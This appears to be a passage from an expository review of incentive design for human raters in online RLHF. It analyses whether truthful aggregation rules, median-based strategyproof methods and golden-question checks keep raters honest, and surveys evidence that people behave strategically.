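Hao and Duan prove that honesty maximises a rater's expected raw weight in the next round, and argue that any misreport therefore lowers its weight in all later rounds. As an earlier section showed, this is right for raw weights if the rater regards the prompts as independent. But a rater's influence depends on its share of the total weight, as Hao and Duan note when they explain why it does not matter that every raw weight shrinks. Freeman and colleagues showed that experts who care about their share can manipulate the rule Hao and Duan use.

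*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), a longer paper, keeps the same rule and extends the claim slightly. Hao and Duan write that honesty is also best for a rater whose satisfaction is any increasing function of its expected total raw weight. They concede that the result is hard to extend to satisfaction that depends on how the weights change along the way. The result also doesn't cover a rater who cares about its share.

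The harm from this gap is probably small, because the learner averages over a batch. With five raters and 100 rounds, the step size is 0.12, so one prompt in a batch of 50 has an effective step size of 0.0024. Frongillo and colleagues proved that reports under Hedge stay within four step sizes of the expert's belief. If that limit carries over to this rule, no sensible rater would misreport by more than about 0.01.

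A calculation like the earlier one for Hedge supports this estimate and gives a tighter limit. It does not come from the published papers. One prompt's outcome changes the logarithm of any rater's raw weight by at most

$$\frac{\eta/m}{1-\eta} = 0.0027$$

A rater's log-odds can therefore differ by at most twice that between the two outcomes. This rule adds a tilt of up to 0.0027 that Hedge does not have, because a given change in loss matters more to a rater that is already doing badly in the batch. The total tilt is at most 0.0082 in log-odds, so by the same steps as for Hedge, the best report is within about 0.002 of the belief for any mixture of target rounds. With only one prompt per round, this bound would be 0.10.

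In most cases the shift would be even smaller. Suppose a rater believes 0.5 about one prompt, its four rivals all report 0, and it cares about its weight in the next round. Under the earlier formula for Hedge, its best report is about 0.5004, which raises its expected share of the weight by less than a billionth. Misreports of 0.002 in every round would add at most 0.4 to the belief regret over 100 rounds, compared with a bound of 27.

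In the 2026 simulations, with 50 raters and 20 prompts per round, the average regret of Hedge did not fall as the game got longer. It should have fallen if raters were acting in their own interest, because the published limit on misreports under Hedge shrinks as T grows and is 0.017 for these settings at 500 rounds. The simulated raters probably misreported by far more than was in their interest. On the measure that matters for influence, both Hedge and the rule that Hao and Duan propose are manipulable, but in batches of this size raters have little to gain from manipulating either.

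A learner that averages reports could do better with Hedge at a much larger step size. For quadratic loss and a step size of 0.5, the standard bound on regret against the reports is $2\ln K$, or 3.2 for five raters, however long the game lasts. With 50 prompts per round, the log-odds calculation limits misreports to 0.005, which adds at most 1 over 100 rounds, for a total of about 4, far below 27.

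These estimates depend on the raters treating prompts as independent. Suppose a rater suspects that customers prefer short answers. If it is wrong about one prompt, it will be wrong about many others in the batch. The limit that Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues proved for contests with correlated events allows misreports in a block of 50 strongly correlated prompts to reach up to 50 times the single-prompt limit, or about 0.48. Averaging over a batch protects the learner much less when its prompts all depend on a few common questions.

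In online RLHF, the newly trained model writes the answers for the next round, so a rater's reports also affect which comparisons it faces later, which doesn't happen in ordinary forecasting. A rater could try to steer the model towards subjects or styles on which the rater predicts customers better than its rivals do. The limits above do not cover this strategy because they all assume that the later questions are fixed.

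### Raters who care what the model does

Hao and Duan begin from the idea that raters want to pull the learner's average towards their own preferences. In their mathematical model, raters instead want as much weight as possible. A rater who wants to move the average has a much stronger reason to exaggerate.

In an example with five equally weighted raters and a step size of 0.12, one rater believes that the first answer is better with probability 0.7 on every prompt, and the other four always report 0.4. If the first rater reports honestly, the average is 0.46. If it reports 1, the average is 0.52, which is closer to its own belief. Given that belief, reporting 1 adds 0.09 to its expected loss, which lowers its raw weight by about 1% a round.

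The next table shows how far this rater expects to move the average above 0.4 over 100 rounds if the other four never change. These rough figures leave out random variation, which matters little in batches of 50.

| Plan | Rater's weight at the end | Average movement of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.43 | 0.092 |
| Report 1 throughout | 0.20 | 0.120 |
| Honest for 38 rounds, then report 1 | 0.28 | 0.130 |

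Always reporting 1 beats honesty, but the rater does better still by reporting honestly at first to build up weight and then switching to always reporting 1. Among plans that switch once, a rater that expects to stay for fewer than about 56 rounds should report 1 from the start. A rater with a longer horizon should be honest for a while, because weight is worth more when there are many rounds left to use it. The learner's trust in this rater is then highest when the rater stops being honest.

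Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who care about the final model, but in an offline setting where each rater judges a fixed set of comparisons once. Each rater has its own reward function, a weighted sum of an answer's features, and can misreport by judging as if it had a different one. The learner wants a model that maximizes the raters' average reward.

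They show that two existing methods for learning from raters with diverse preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting. Under one of them, a single strategic rater can reduce the average reward from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. In their example, the rater disagrees strongly with everyone else and overstates its preference about a feature that nobody, including the rater, really cares about. The method then gives the rater's judgements too much influence over the model.

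Making RLHF strategyproof can lower the average reward across raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this by turning any strategyproof method into a voting rule and applying the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one rater gives a low average reward when all the others disagree, and so does choosing between two fixed options when nobody likes either. With k raters, every strategyproof method can therefore end up with only 1/k of the best possible average reward, even with unlimited data.

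They avoid this worst case by assuming that the learner can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour separately, and then taking a median. Suppose three raters value longer answers at −1, 0.2 and 0.6. The average is −0.07, and the third rater can raise it to 0.4 by acting as if its value were 2. The median is 0.2 either way, so the third rater gains nothing by exaggerating. Their algorithm estimates each rater's values from that rater's comparisons, takes the median for each feature, and picks the model that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data.

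The estimates contain errors, so the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. With $n$ comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors. The result requires each rater's comparisons to cover the whole range of possible model behaviour, which is broader coverage than RLHF normally needs.

The two analyses reach opposite conclusions about the median because they assume raters with different goals. A rater that wants to be the median copies the others, while a rater that wants the median close to its own view can do no better than report that view. A developer therefore needs to know its raters' goals to choose a rule that keeps them honest.

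In practice, many raters only pick the better answer and cannot state a probability, which limits how much they can exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if raters can misreport only which answer they prefer, and not how strongly, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote. This result applies when raters make the same choice every time they see the same pair. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead let raters change how often they choose each answer, so they can signal a stronger preference than they have.

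Neither approach covers raters who care about the model and also judge it over many rounds. The one-shot analysis has no later rounds in which exaggerating could lower a rater's weight, and the online analysis assumes that raters want only weight. The 38-round plan above is an example of this combined case, and no algorithm with a proven guarantee for it appears to exist.

### Finding out which answer was better

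The update rule needs a true label for every pair of answers. Hao and Duan get it from customers' experience of the released model, but customers may disagree. If 60% of them would prefer the first answer, one customer's choice is a random draw from that split. The rule then rewards raters for predicting customers' choices, so a rater whose taste is unusual has an incentive to report what they expect others to like. Hao and Duan's model avoids this problem by assuming that the strength of a rater's preference equals the probability they assign to the customer agreeing.

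Their 2026 paper turns to tasks where the learner can check the facts later. Drivers using a navigation app might judge whether a road is congested, which pavement sensors can later confirm. Mobile devices might judge whether a radio channel is free, which later signals can confirm. The paper acknowledges that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such verification. Even in these tasks, the learner could wait and train the model on the confirmed answers, so it would need raters only if the model had to be updated sooner.

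They used the radio task to test their rule on real data. Using about 500,000 recorded transmissions, they retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, over 20 rounds to tell busy channels from free ones. They measured how often the retrained model was right where the original was wrong. Their rule beat Hedge, the median and three other ways of combining reports at every size of GPT-2 they tried.

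The 2026 paper shows that the rule tolerates verification errors if they are independent of the reports. Suppose the learner records the wrong answer 10% of the time. A rater who assigns probability 0.9 to the first option expects the recorded answer to favour that option with probability 0.82, and so reports 0.82. In general, an error rate of $\varepsilon$ shifts the best report by at most $\varepsilon$ and adds at most $2\varepsilon$ to the average regret per round.

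The errors are not independent if the learner infers the right answer from the raters themselves. A common method estimates the true answers and the raters' reliability together, repeating until the two sets of estimates agree. Suppose the learner estimates that each of five raters is right 70% of the time, based on the equivalent of ten earlier judgements. If four favour the first answer, the fifth raises its estimated reliability to 0.73 by agreeing and lowers it to 0.64 by dissenting, whichever answer is right. So a rater who privately favours the second answer still does better to side with the majority. The researchers also give a case where most raters are always wrong in the same way, and the method trusts them over the one who is always right.

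Economists have designed payments to reward honest judgements when nobody can observe the truth, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses them in connection with RLHF. One example is the Bayesian truth serum, which also asks people to predict how others will answer and rewards answers that are more common than predicted. These schemes determine payments for one set of answers. To use them in online RLHF, a developer would have to turn the scores into weights, and the difficulties with shares and later rounds would return.

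### Keeping and dropping raters

Many raters have no gradually changing weight to protect, because the company either keeps them or stops giving them work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe current quality control as an honour code or laborious checks by experts. They quote a worker on Outlier, a platform for AI training tasks, who wrote that people cheated and then complained that they "got kicked off and didn't get paid".

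A rater who wants to stay is in the position of the contestant for a single prize, except that it has to beat a pass mark instead of its rivals. Suppose a company asks ten check questions, scores reported probabilities by quadratic loss, and keeps raters whose average loss is below a certain level. A rater has a 70% chance of being right on each question and believes 0.7 each time:

| Highest average loss allowed | Chance of staying if honest | Chance of staying with a misreport |
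|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3% | 15%, reporting 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 85% | 100%, reporting 0.5 |

If the pass mark is strict, the rater exaggerates and hopes to pass by luck. If it is lenient, the rater reports 0.5 on everything, which guarantees that it stays but gives the company no information. A proper loss does not help, because a pass mark turns the total loss into a yes-or-no result. The company could instead keep each rater with a probability that falls linearly with the rater's average loss, but it would then sometimes lose its best raters.

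Liu and colleagues study a simpler problem, in which the company cannot see how much effort the rater makes. The company pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the rater passes a test on n hidden check questions, called golden questions. If effort were fixed above the pass mark, the chance of an unlucky failure would fall exponentially as n grew. But a rater who is almost sure to pass has a reason to work less, so effort falls towards the pass mark and the result stays uncertain. In the best possible design, the variance of the result falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\ln n}$. Going from 25 to 100 check questions reduces it by a factor of about 2.4.

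Check questions should have clear answers and look like the other questions. Liu and colleagues find them by selecting the pairs of responses about which a reward model, a program trained to predict human preferences, is most certain. On most of their six data sets, the model agreed with human raters on over 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. In an experiment with 90 paid participants, they compared these questions with obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Passing the disguised checks better predicted how accurately a participant answered the remaining questions.

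The reward model was trained on earlier raters' answers, so it is most confident where those raters agreed. On questions of taste, a rater who wants to keep the job should therefore give the answer they expect most people to give. They have to do this on every such question because they can't tell which ones are checks. This matters less for questions with plain factual answers.

A long horizon can help here, because a rater who expects another year of work has more to lose by failing a test than one who plans to leave next week, and so has more reason to make an effort. Liu and colleagues use a single bonus and do not model retention over several rounds. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) also studies how to assess preference annotators and give them incentives.

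### Whether raters look ahead

No published study appears to have measured whether, or how far, the raters of language models look ahead. The closest evidence comes from music recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) asked in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* whether people change their behaviour to influence what an algorithm will offer them later. In their model, a naive user responds to each song without considering later recommendations, while a strategic user may choose a less enjoyable response now to get better songs later.

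They built a music player and gave it to 750 participants. They told half that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest only that the researchers wanted to learn about musical tastes. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned preferences, and then listened again. The researchers controlled the songs, so the algorithm's reactions could not affect the comparison.

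Participants who read that the algorithm mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" clicked these buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. The promise of recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure. The researchers argue that a wish to please the experimenters cannot explain the pattern. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they behaved strategically on real platforms. Some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones, and others used private browsing or separate accounts for different moods.

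The experiment shows that ordinary people can be forward-looking about their feedback, but it had only one later reward, so it could not measure how far ahead they plan. The listeners also expected to use the recommendations themselves, whereas a hired rater may never use the finished model and may care only about pay. People who rate a chatbot's answers during their own conversations are closer to the listeners, particularly if the chatbot adapts to each user.

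There is more evidence of hired raters misreporting to get work than of them trying to steer a model. Hao and Duan cite studies of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which many workers gave false answers to screening questions. To qualify for better-paid tasks, some claimed personal characteristics or devices they did not have.

Developers could also unintentionally make raters more forward-looking. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) finds that raters' beliefs about a system's abilities affect which behaviour they prefer. One video of the system in action changed their preferences significantly. The paper suggests alternating training with new demonstrations so that raters judge the system as it currently is, and notes that this may also show them how their preferences influence the system. Raters who see that influence have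 the information they need to plan ahead.

The slow pace of online RLHF may limit how much raters gain from planning ahead. With five raters and a step size of 0.12, a newcomer with a tenth of an established rater's raw weight and an average loss 0.1 lower could need up to 193 rounds to catch up, by the formula in the 2026 paper. With weekly updates, that is nearly four years. Few hired raters are likely to stay that long. One who expects to leave within months has little reason to build up weight, and their strongest incentive is to pass the next check.
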